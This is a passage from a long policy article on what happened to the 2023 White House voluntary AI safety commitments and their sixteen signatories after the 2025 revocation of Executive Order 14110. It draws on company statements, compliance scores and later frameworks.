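# What became of the White House AI commitments after the 2025 change of administration

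## What the companies promised the White House, and what backed the promises

The White House AI commitments are eight voluntary promises about the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI models. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made them to President Joe Biden's administration between July 2023 and July 2024. All but one joined in 2023, which is why the promises are called the "2023 commitments" for short. They had no penalty for breaking them and no set end date.

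Nobody has formally withdrawn the commitments. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on AI, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. But the commitments were separate from the order, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that its end did not undo them. The government did, however, stop looking after them. In September 2026 Trump and six companies signed a different set, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls.

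### The eight promises

The Biden administration published the text in July 2023 under the title *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The first two promises come under the heading of safety, the next two under security and the remaining four under trust. In plain words, the companies undertook to:

1. Test their models for dangers, with their own staff and with outside experts. The usual name for this is red-teaming, which Biden defined, in the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The testers try to make the model fail or do harm. They might check, for example, whether it can make copies of itself.
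2. Work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. A company could do this by joining a forum where developers compare the tricks that users have tried in order to get round safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run the model, so a company should give access only to staff whose jobs require it.
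4. Give outsiders a reason to find and report flaws. A company that already pays for reports of ordinary software bugs could extend the scheme, known as a bug bounty, to its AI systems.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. A picture generator might stamp each image with a hidden watermark that identifies the service that made it.
6. Publish what their models can and cannot do, and which uses suit them. Developers now commonly do this in a system card, a report that comes out with a model and covers its abilities, limits and safety tests. It should include, for instance, the results of the adversarial tests that the company ran to judge whether the model was fit for release.
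7. Put a priority on research into harms to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. One thing this asks of a company is to empower its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of its products.
8. Build advanced AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as the early detection of cancer.

Some of these promises are much firmer than others. The fourth is firm because a company either runs a bounty scheme that covers its AI systems or does not, though even a very narrow scheme can count. In the seventh, the companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, and it is hard to think of anything that would plainly breach that promise. To grade the companies, Wang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. The two agreed on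 363 of the 480 scores, about three-quarters, and the team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

The text also has gaps, which Ee and O'Brien noted soon after the announcement in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The promise on AI-generated content does not cover writing. The text does not specify when a company may release its model weights for anyone to download, an issue on which Meta disagreed with most of the other companies. Nor did the companies say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, so a company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking the letter of its promises. The promises about particular models apply only to new ones more powerful than an existing benchmark, which the White House changed between the first and second rounds of signatories.

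### Sixteen companies in three rounds

On 21 July 2023, Biden brought the first seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The announcement survives as the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. In September 2023 the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. It added Apple as the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after the company launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features.

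The second group joined on slightly different terms. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for the September round, keeps the eight headings but adds several qualifications that the July text lacks. Companies are to attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. A new sentence in the opening paragraph recognises that companies have different responsibilities, depending on their part in making and using AI. These changes made some sense because the newcomers were a mixed group. Scale AI, for example, mainly supplied labelled data, and a promise to guard the weights of one's most powerful unreleased model means little to a firm that hardly trains models. Wang and colleagues similarly complain that some promises did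 not fit because the White House put the same ones to companies with such different businesses.

FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written after the 2024 election, notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was never publicly named as a signatory to the 2023 commitments. It is unclear whether the White House didn't ask or the company declined. Musk did sign Trump's accord in 2026, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The other five companies in the accord had all made the 2023 commitments.

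### What stood behind promises without penalties

A company that broke its promises faced no fine, and the White House set up no body to check compliance. Wang and colleagues regard the lack of checking as the main flaw in the design, because the companies made their promises in public but nobody arranged for the public to learn whether they kept them. The promises still had some backing, nearly all of it from the government.

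Attention from the White House was part of what backed the promises. The president had put his name to the announcement, and the White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", which gave them some reason to have an answer ready. Google published an account of its progress in 2023 and Salesforce in autumn 2024. FedScoop took these updates as some evidence that the promises had pushed companies to be more open.

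Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The White House said it built on the promises of the first fifteen companies. The order led to the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, AISI reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes this testing as building on both the order and the voluntary commitments.

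AISI gave the companies somebody in government to share information with. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories on whether they shared non-public information about their models with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point, both because of their agreements with AISI. The other fourteen belonged to a consortium that AISI ran, but the researchers found no evidence that companies used it to share such information. Company behaviour on this promise was therefore directly linked to one government office. The Commerce Department renamed that office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and changed its remit.

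The last thing backing the promises was the prospect of law. In its preface to the July 2023 text, the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In his speech that day, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments "a promising step" and said that managing the risks would require new laws, regulations and oversight. In September the White House described them as a bridge to government action. The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A firm that expects binding rules within a few years has good reason to start early and to help shape them, but it loses that reason if it stops expecting them. Ee and O'Brien wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how much force such promises would have without legislation.

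Industry also provided some backing. Five days after the first announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an association for sharing safety practices among developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Wang and colleagues found that these six companies met 74% of the indicators on average, compared with 41% for the other ten signatories. Membership may have little to do with the gap, since the six include the largest developers, which have the most staff to write safety documents. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the earliest signatories scored well because their business already fitted the promises.

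That suspicion affects how much a change of president should have mattered. If companies tested their models because of White House scrutiny, testing should have declined when the scrutiny ended, but little need have changed if they would have tested anyway. Observers were already divided on this in late 2024. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that under Trump there would be less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought it unlikely that companies would stop investing in many of the areas the promises covered, even if the promises went away.

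### Public reference, stated adherence and conduct

The question of whether a company still keeps to the 2023 commitments has three parts, and each needs its own evidence: whether the company still mentions the commitments on its website or in its documents (public reference), whether it says it still follows them (stated adherence), and whether it does what it promised (conduct).

A company may do only some of the following: list the commitments on its website, say it stands by them, and follow them. Its website alone can therefore mislead. In an invented example, Larkfield AI joins in 2023 and lists the eight promises on its website. Two years later the page disappears in a redesign, and a spokesman tells a reporter that Larkfield stands by every promise. That autumn the company releases its strongest model yet without any testing by outside experts, which falls short of its promise on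 red-teaming. A competitor leaves its 2023 page up and declines to comment to the same reporter, but brings in outside testers before every release.

There were gaps in how companies kept their promises while Biden was still in office. A year after the first promises, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported the findings of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work. OpenAI had a bug bounty, but it excluded problems with the models themselves. The bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the July 2023 text specifically mentions that danger. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking ability, which might be a precursor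 to self-copying. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the promises, often weakly. A shortfall in 2025 or 2026 therefore can't be attributed to the change of administration without evidence that the company had done better before.

For that comparison the scores of Wang and colleagues are the best starting point available, because they used only what companies had published by 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump took office. The average signatory met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had joined only that July. The worst results were on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no score above 66.7% it cannot be that high.)

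These scores measure published evidence, so they can mislead in both directions. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but only eight made models that produce any, so at least six passed because they had nothing to label. A zero may mean only that a company published nothing on that promise. Apart from the sixth promise, on public reports, the companies never agreed to publish how they were keeping their promises. They also had a decent reason not to describe in detail how they protected model weights, since that would help a thief.

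## The revocation of Executive Order 14110

On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order revoking Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI. Three days later he signed a second order telling agencies to review what they had done under Biden's. People often confuse Trump's two orders, neither of which mentions the 2023 commitments.

### Two orders in four days

Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Its second section lists the Biden orders and memoranda being revoked. Trump put the total at 78 in a follow-up order that March, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Order 14110 is item (ggg), between an order on Covid vaccination rules and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Trump gave no reason specific to AI. In the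 opening of the order, he criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and AI appears only in the title of Order 14110.

In Executive Order 14179 of 23 January, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told three of his advisers to review "actions taken pursuant to the revoked Executive Order 14110" and identify any that might hinder American dominance in AI. Agencies would then "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions where the law allowed. The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

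The phrase "the revoked Executive Order 14110" in Order 14179 shows that Biden's order had already been revoked by then. But the first section of Order 14179 also says that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", which probably explains much of the confusion about which order revoked Biden's. Trump later credited the revocation to the wrong order in a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His earlier letter to Congress, which the White House sent on 17 March 2025, correctly named Order 14148, as does the note in the US Code reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

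The OECD's database of AI policies (2026) contains a more misleading error. Its entry dates Order 14179 to 20 January and describes it as revoking both Order 14110 "and all actions taken under it", which would lead a reader to conclude that everything built under Biden's order disappeared at once. Agencies actually had to review their actions case by case, and some of what they had built survived, including AISI, which the Commerce Department kept and later renamed.

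### The duty to report to the government

Most of Order 14110 was instructions to federal agencies. Its main requirement for AI developers was to report to the government, and this was the most important legal obligation that ended when the order was revoked.

The duty covered companies that were building, or intended to build, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order, as published in the Federal Register, let the Commerce Department set its own technical threshold. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical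 capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would take about twelve days to reach the threshold for a general-purpose model.

The order required developers to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and how the model had done in red-teaming. The results had to cover biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and whether a model could replicate itself. These requirements overlapped heavily with the first three of the 2023 commitments, on testing, sharing information and protecting weights. For the largest models, the order turned part of a voluntary promise to share information into a legal duty. But it only required companies to report, and did not stop them from releasing a model that had tested badly.

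Biden needed a statute to impose this on private companies, and he used the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security held this power. The bureau argued in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software were adopting AI, so the government needed to know which companies were building the strongest models, how reliable those models were and how well they could withstand cyberattacks.

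The bureau used this power apparently only once, on 26 January 2024, when it issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at a Stanford event, and the aim was to learn about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies.

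A single survey could not provide the ongoing reports that the order called for. The law firm Winston & Strawn explained in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) that under the bureau's existing rules, nobody had to report anything until they received a survey. In September 2024 the bureau therefore proposed that companies report every quarter, without waiting for a survey, any training run or cluster above the threshold that they planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions. The bureau called the January survey a "pilot" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

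The proposal never took effect. The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the election, and the bureau had issued no final rule when Trump revoked the order behind it. The Commerce Department does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal.

There is also no known case of the government penalising a company for failing to report. The bureau treated survey answers as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how fully the companies complied. The duty initially applied to few companies. In its proposal, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it wrote that the training threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It expected that number to grow as the technology advanced, so the government mainly lost reports that it would have received later. Revoking an executive order does not change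 a statute, so the government kept the underlying power, and the new administration could have sent out its own survey.

### Why the revocation did not reach the commitments

The commitments predate Executive Order 14110. When the second group of companies joined in September 2023, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described an executive order as still in development. Only Apple joined after the order was issued, and it did so under the existing voluntary scheme.

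Order 14110 refers to the commitments in a passage on foreign policy, where Biden told the State Department to encourage allies to support "voluntary commitments similar to those that United States companies have made". Trump's revocation ended that instruction, which had never placed any duty on the companies.

The review that Trump ordered on 23 January did not cover the commitments either, because it was limited to actions taken under Order 14110, and the commitments are companies' statements of what they intend to do. In September 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025), the president's science office, asked the public to identify federal statutes, regulations, guidance and other government requirements that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. That request also did not cover the commitments, since they are not government requirements.

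The Trump administration is not known to have withdrawn, reaffirmed or even named the commitments in any document from 2025. The two January orders don't mention them, and neither does the March letter to Congress. The new White House may have decided to let the commitments fade, or it may not have thought about them.

### The archived pages

The commitments disappeared from the White House's live website. The National Archives' *Presidential Transitions* explains that an incoming administration takes over the whitehouse.gov domain. The Archives keeps a frozen copy of the old site at a different address, which now holds the 2023 text, the announcements and Biden's speech. A banner on the speech's page labels it "historical material" and warns that the website is no longer updated.

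The National Archives puts that banner on every outgoing president's site, so its presence above the commitments is not evidence that Trump cancelled them. *Archived Presidential White House Websites* also lists "Artificial Intelligence for the American People", a site from Trump's first term that went into the archive in January 2021.

After the move, the government's record of the commitments would stay the same even if a company left or a new one joined, because the Archives does not modify the pages.

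The officials who might have asked companies about their progress had also left. The White House's 2023 promise of reminders to the companies was made only on behalf of "the Biden-Harris administration", as quoted in ASIS International's *Major Tech Companies Commit to Voluntarily Regulate Development of AI*. Order 14110 had also created a White House AI Council of cabinet members and senior advisers, whose work included "industry engagement". The revocation removed the council's legal basis. Trump appointed his own AI advisers, but neither January order assigned them to follow up on the 2023 commitments.

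### The AI Action Plan

Those advisers spent the first half of 2025 working on the plan that Order 14179 had asked for. The White House released it on 23 July as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed it as the president's advisers on science, AI and national security. They said its objective was to set out policies to achieve "the President's vision of global AI dominance", according to the copy that Chiang posted online. The main rival in the race is China. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) notes that the plan treats winning the race as fundamental to national security.

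The plan contains more than 90 federal actions, which Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* sorts under its three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of the innovation section is about removing obstacles. Agency heads are to review Biden-era AI policies and revoke any that might impede innovation, according to GRIP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan entitled Winning the Race*. The plan also gives the government new work, such as having the Commerce and State Departments help companies export American AI. Hujber, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, describes a proposed research hub to study how AI affects jobs.

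A few of these aims resemble those of the 2023 commitments. The eighth commitment was for companies to support training for workers, and the plan calls for retraining them for an economy that uses more AI. But the plan does not replace the commitments, because it is addressed to different people. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

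The plan probably mattered more to the companies for what it implied about future law. The prospect of binding rules had helped back the commitments, and the Trump White House was now telling agencies to look for rules to remove. A company could reasonably conclude that federal safety regulation had become less likely.

### Whether Trump "repealed" the commitments

Trump's revocation of the order did not legally repeal the 2023 commitments, though people sometimes say it did. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, but not a promise that Google or Meta has made. AGORA makes the same distinction by listing the White House's July 2023 announcement as a document enacted by a private-sector company.

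The White House's text of the commitments does not say that the companies owe them to the government, and Biden spoke that day of the industry's "fundamental obligation to Americans". This weakens one possible defense of the claim, which is that the White House received the promises, so a new president could release the companies from them. Even if one could, Trump is not known to have told the companies in 2025 that they were free of their promises.

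The revocation may even have helped keep the commitments nominally in effect. The companies intended them to last only until regulations covered much the same issues. A final reporting rule, which was never issued, would have given a company at least an argument that parts of the commitments had expired.

The claim is right about the government's side of the arrangement. Within a few days of taking office, Trump ended the reporting requirement, the AI Council and the instruction to promote the commitments abroad. After that, a company that quietly dropped a commitment had little reason to expect the White House to raise the matter.

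## What the sixteen signatories have said since the 2024 election

Between Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they planned to keep the 2023 commitments. Inflection AI and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Four companies replied in general terms and two declined to comment. FedScoop reported no answer from the other seven.

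In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, began a second inquiry, asking signatories what they had done about each promise. It later published correspondence containing accounts from six of them, including three of the seven for which FedScoop had no answer (Brennan Center, 2025).

The table lists the companies' replies to FedScoop and each company's latest known reference to the commitments. The last column shows the score Wang and colleagues gave each company for its public evidence up to the end of 2024.

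| Company | Reply to FedScoop, late 2024 | Latest known reference after that survey | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Its commitments remain | Email to the Brennan Center, 16 January 2025 | 37% |
| Scale AI | Intends to follow through | None known | 37% |
| Nvidia | Position unchanged | None known | 50% |
| OpenAI | General | Safety page, as it stood on 12 May 2026 (probably means the 2023 commitments) | 83% |
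| Amazon | General | Web page listing the promises, online in January 2026 | 67% |
| IBM | General | None known | 53% |
| Salesforce | General | None known | 50% |
| Anthropic | Declined to comment | Removed them from its website (next section) | 80% |
| Microsoft | Declined to comment | None known | 73% |
| Google | None reported | Email to the Brennan Center, 17 January 2025 | 77% |
| Palantir | None reported | Email to the Brennan Center, 17 January 2025 | 37% |
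| Stability AI | None reported | Email to the Brennan Center, 21 January 2025 | 37% |
| Meta | None reported | None known | 67% |
| Adobe | None reported | None known | 37% or 50% |
| Cohere | None reported | None known | 43% |
| Apple | None reported | None known | 13% |

"None known" is a weak finding, especially for the smaller companies, which may well have a reference somewhere on their websites.

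### What the answers establish

Scale AI said most explicitly that it would keep its commitments, though its statement is not evidence that it has. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the company "intends to follow through on our White House voluntary commitments" and looked forward to working with Trump's administration.

Inflection told FedScoop that its commitments remained. In January it told the Brennan Center that it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams to evaluate our AI models". It had promised testing by outside experts eighteen months earlier, so by its own account it seems not to have fully kept the first of its eight commitments, even though it still stood by all of them.

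The meaning of Nvidia's answer depends on its earlier position. Nvidia joined the commitments in September 2023, so the natural reading is that it still stood by them, but the spokesperson did not say so explicitly.

Amazon's is the most interesting of the four general answers because it mentioned neither the White House nor the 2023 commitments. Shannon Kellogg, a vice-president for public policy at its cloud business, said Amazon was "committed to continued collaboration with policymakers" and the AI community. The statement closely follows a passage on the page where Amazon lists the commitments, but on that page Amazon names the White House first among its collaborators and says it "supports these voluntary commitments".

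Amazon and Stability AI both treated their commitments to the Biden White House as still standing after Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Amazon told the Brennan Center on 28 January that it was still investing in AI safety "in line with those commitments". Stability AI had sent its own account the day after the revocation.

OpenAI also gave more detail when the Brennan Center asked it a more specific question. It had told FedScoop that it would work with Trump's administration as it had with Biden's, and pointed to two posts by its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 16 January it sent the Brennan Center a long account of its work on all eight promises.

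In its reply to FedScoop, IBM argued against mandatory third-party audits and against discussions of existential risk that it considered unscientific. A company could hold these views about future policy and still keep every promise it made in 2023. Salesforce spoke of creating "guardrails" for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, but did not say whether the promises still applied.

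A refusal to comment establishes even less. The Brennan Center asked Microsoft about both the White House promises and a separate 2024 accord on AI and elections, but Microsoft's reply of 22 January covered only elections. The reply came from an official who worked on information integrity, so the omission may reflect who received the request rather than a decision by Microsoft. Missing answers in FedScoop's reporting are no easier to interpret. FedScoop had no answer to report from Google, but within weeks Google had sent the Brennan Center a report arranged under all eight promises.

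Across the two inquiries, eight of the sixteen signatories affirmed the commitments or reported progress on them between the election and the end of January 2025. The other eight had not necessarily abandoned the commitments, which did not require companies to renew them when the president changed.

Another difference is that FedScoop asked about the future, while the Brennan Center asked about progress so far, and a company can report past work without promising to continue it. Some of the reported progress was loosely connected to the promises. For instance, under the promise to share information about risks, Google listed its contribution of tools to a federal pilot programme that gives researchers access to AI resources.

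The companies' accounts offer some clues about whether the commitments changed anything. Palantir cited a bug bounty it had started in 2019, four years before it joined, so the commitments can't have prompted it. Palantir also pointed out that most of the commitments were written for companies that build foundation models, which was not its main business. Stability AI set up its internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after joining. The commitments may have prompted that, though the company could have had other reasons, such as pressure over the misuse of its image generators.

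The Brennan Center did not publish a grade for these accounts. Its original request had described a report on both sets of promises, but *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates only the elections accord. Even for that accord, the Brennan Center relied on the companies' own reports without verifying them.

### References in 2025 and 2026

The companies' newer safety documents tend to cite promises other than the White House commitments. On 7 February 2025, three weeks after its account to the Brennan Center, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* for an AI summit in Paris. OpenAI introduces it as a report on promises from earlier summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul, although the title sounds as if it refers to the White House commitments.

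In May 2024, Google and fifteen other developers signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, committing to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. Amazon says its Frontier Model Safety Framework is consistent with its endorsement of the commitments, and Meta ties the scope of its Frontier AI Framework to them.

Seoul was the obvious choice to cite because the White House had not asked for frameworks of this kind, so citing it is little sign of hostility to the 2023 commitments. The Seoul promises were also not particularly associated with Biden, which may have made companies more comfortable mentioning them in 2025, but no company is known to have given that as a reason.

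Microsoft's documents show a similar shift. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentions "fulfilling our voluntary commitments", but this refers to Microsoft's promise to submit that report under a scheme set up by the G7 group of rich democracies. A search of company documents for "voluntary commitments" could therefore easily overcount references to the White House commitments.

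By 2026 the companies were also citing laws. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework that year, which CIO Dive reported was a response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and cited the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) recounts how the company's internal AI rules developed, including the generative AI requirements it added in 2023. That history does not mention the White House promises. The report does describe how Microsoft rewrote its rules after analysing more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

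The same Microsoft report describes plenty of work that the 2023 commitments called for. The company's red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Microsoft also says it adds watermarks and provenance metadata (a record of where content came from) to AI-generated material. So Microsoft appears to be doing at least some of what it promised, though it doesn't cite the promise as its reason. These are the company's own descriptions, and they don't show how thorough the tests were or whether the results ever delayed a release.

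Among the five largest developers apart from Anthropic, Amazon has the clearest surviving reference to the commitments. Its page listing them was still online in January 2026, and in March 2025 its website also had an account of what Amazon had learned from the first year. These pages are weaker evidence of current policy than their dates suggest. The list looks old, since it refers to "continued collaboration with the White House" in much the same terms as the original announcements, and a company can leave an old page online without deciding to.

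OpenAI's most recent reference to the commitments is on one of its safety pages. *Voluntary Government AI Safety Commitments*, from ConductAtlas, a third party that keeps copies of company policies, records the page as it stood on 12 May 2026. OpenAI said on the page that it had made "voluntary commitments to the US government", including on safety research, information sharing, cybersecurity and research into societal risks. It did not name the 2023 text but was very probably referring to it, because the list matches several of the eight promises and covers much more than OpenAI's testing agreement with the government. OpenAI's May 2024 post on its safety practices and voluntary commitments was still online in June 2026.

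For Google, the latest known reference is the January 2025 email. There is none for Meta after the election.

Anthropic is the only company found to have removed the commitments from its website, though a systematic check of all sixteen sites might find another. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed hundreds of company documents, complained that companies often withdraw documents or bury them several layers deep, so a removal could easily go unnoticed.

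### The 2024 scores as a baseline for conduct

For conduct, the baseline is the scoring by Wang and colleagues, in which the average signatory met about half of the indicators. (The abstract on the journal's page for Wang and colleagues gives that average as 52%, and the paper itself as 53.3%. The difference seems to come from Adobe, whose score the paper prints as 36.7%, although its group averages work only if Adobe scored 50%.)

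Scores varied widely from one promise to another. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content but only 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, where eight companies scored zero. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest in that area, each meeting two of the three indicators.

Some parts of the promises were rarely fulfilled, even by the leading companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for all the listed dangers. Only Google and Inflection satisfied the researchers that they had empowered their trust and safety teams; OpenAI did not, despite having the highest total score. No company scored on helping citizens understand what AI can do and how it might affect them, although several had training courses or other educational work.

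A single score can't show what the new administration changed, partly because all the evidence behind it predates Trump's return. The researchers would have to score the companies again in the same way to measure a change, and even then it would be hard to know what caused the change.

If OpenAI, which met 25 of the 30 indicators, met 28 in a second round, its score would rise from 83% to 93%. It might have improved its safety programme, or California might now require it to publish something it had been doing privately for years. A fall would be ambiguous too, because the researchers judged several indicators on each company's flagship model, and a company could replace that model with a less thoroughly documented one for reasons unrelated to Trump.

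Inflection scored zero for protecting model weights. Then, on 16 January 2025, it told the Brennan Center that it encrypted its weights and restricted access to authorised staff who had passed additional background checks. If Inflection had published these details a month earlier, it might well have earned a point or two without changing its security.

The scores can also miss a decline, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company could therefore weaken its protections considerably and keep its score if its earlier steps still counted.

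Isolating the effect of the White House would require some idea of what companies would have done without it. Researchers could compare signatories with similar developers that never joined, such as xAI, before and after January 2025, but there are few such developers and they differ from the signatories in many other ways. Wang and colleagues recommend a more practical step for future schemes, which is for companies to publish a report on what they have done about six months after making a promise. The report would also help clarify whether the promise had changed what they did.

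### How the forecasts turned out

FedScoop also asked three policy experts what would happen to the commitments under Trump. Turner Lee expected safety to become a lower priority and federal pressure to decrease. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute expected less pressure on companies to be open about their training data and the risks of their models. Zweifel-Keegan thought much of the work itself would probably continue.

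These forecasts are compatible if companies would have done much of the work anyway, which FedScoop thought likely. Trivedi called the promises broad and not "game-changing".

Turner Lee's forecast fits 2025 well, because the White House was then looking for AI rules to remove, but it fits the period from mid-2026 less well. On 2 June Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, and the White House said in early August that it had met its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the plan a shift for an administration that had favoured light regulation.

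*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 4 August the White House brought in companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that they agreed to an arrangement that lets the government review frontier models. All five had made the 2023 commitments. The federal government was therefore paying attention to safety again, at least on security, but through a new scheme rather than those commitments.

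Turner Lee had also suggested that companies without ties to Trump might not be included. That was too pessimistic about the largest developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft and various smaller companies also attended. But the known guest lists are incomplete, so we can't tell from them whether the White House left out any signatory that wanted to come.

Trivedi's forecast has held up better. According to Fortune, the White House did not plan to publish the 2026 framework and would share its details only with companies that might take part, whereas Biden's White House had published what it asked of companies. There may be good reasons to keep parts of a security test secret, since developers could prepare their models for published questions, but that would hardly justify withholding the whole framework.

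Pressure for openness did grow elsewhere. California's law requires developers to disclose how they manage risks. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that New York and Illinois had also advanced frontier safety legislation, and welcomed it as progress towards a common national baseline. This does not contradict Trivedi's forecast, which concerned pressure from the administration, but by 2026 companies faced more outside pressure than a reader of the FedScoop article might have expected.

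Those laws also make Zweifel-Keegan's forecast harder to test, because they gave companies new legal reasons to work on safety. Microsoft's red-teaming and OpenAI's new framework are good evidence that the largest developers kept doing that work, but not that they would have continued without outside pressure. There is much less evidence about smaller signatories such as Cohere or Stability AI.

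## Anthropic's removal of the commitments from its website

Anthropic declined to tell FedScoop whether it would keep the 2023 commitments, and a few months later it removed them from its website. The removal became public in early March 2025, six weeks after Trump took office, so politics seemed the obvious reason. Anthropic said it still followed the commitments, and it had restored them to the site by late August.

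### How the commitments left the page

The commitments had been on a page where Anthropic tracked its voluntary promises. Anthropic launched the page in November 2024, about three weeks after Trump won the election. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported that the page listed 72 promises from the previous 16 months. That period began in late July 2023, when Anthropic joined the commitments at the White House, so the page's first version almost certainly included them.

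Anthropic's policy chief told reporters that the company wanted to "walk the walk" and that the page could begin standard-setting for AI providers. The White House had never asked for such a page. The page partly supplied the public accounting that Wang and colleagues found missing from the whole scheme.

Anthropic then renamed the page, which had been called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments". By March 2025 it was part of a larger "Transparency Hub", which also had pages on platform security and Anthropic's models.

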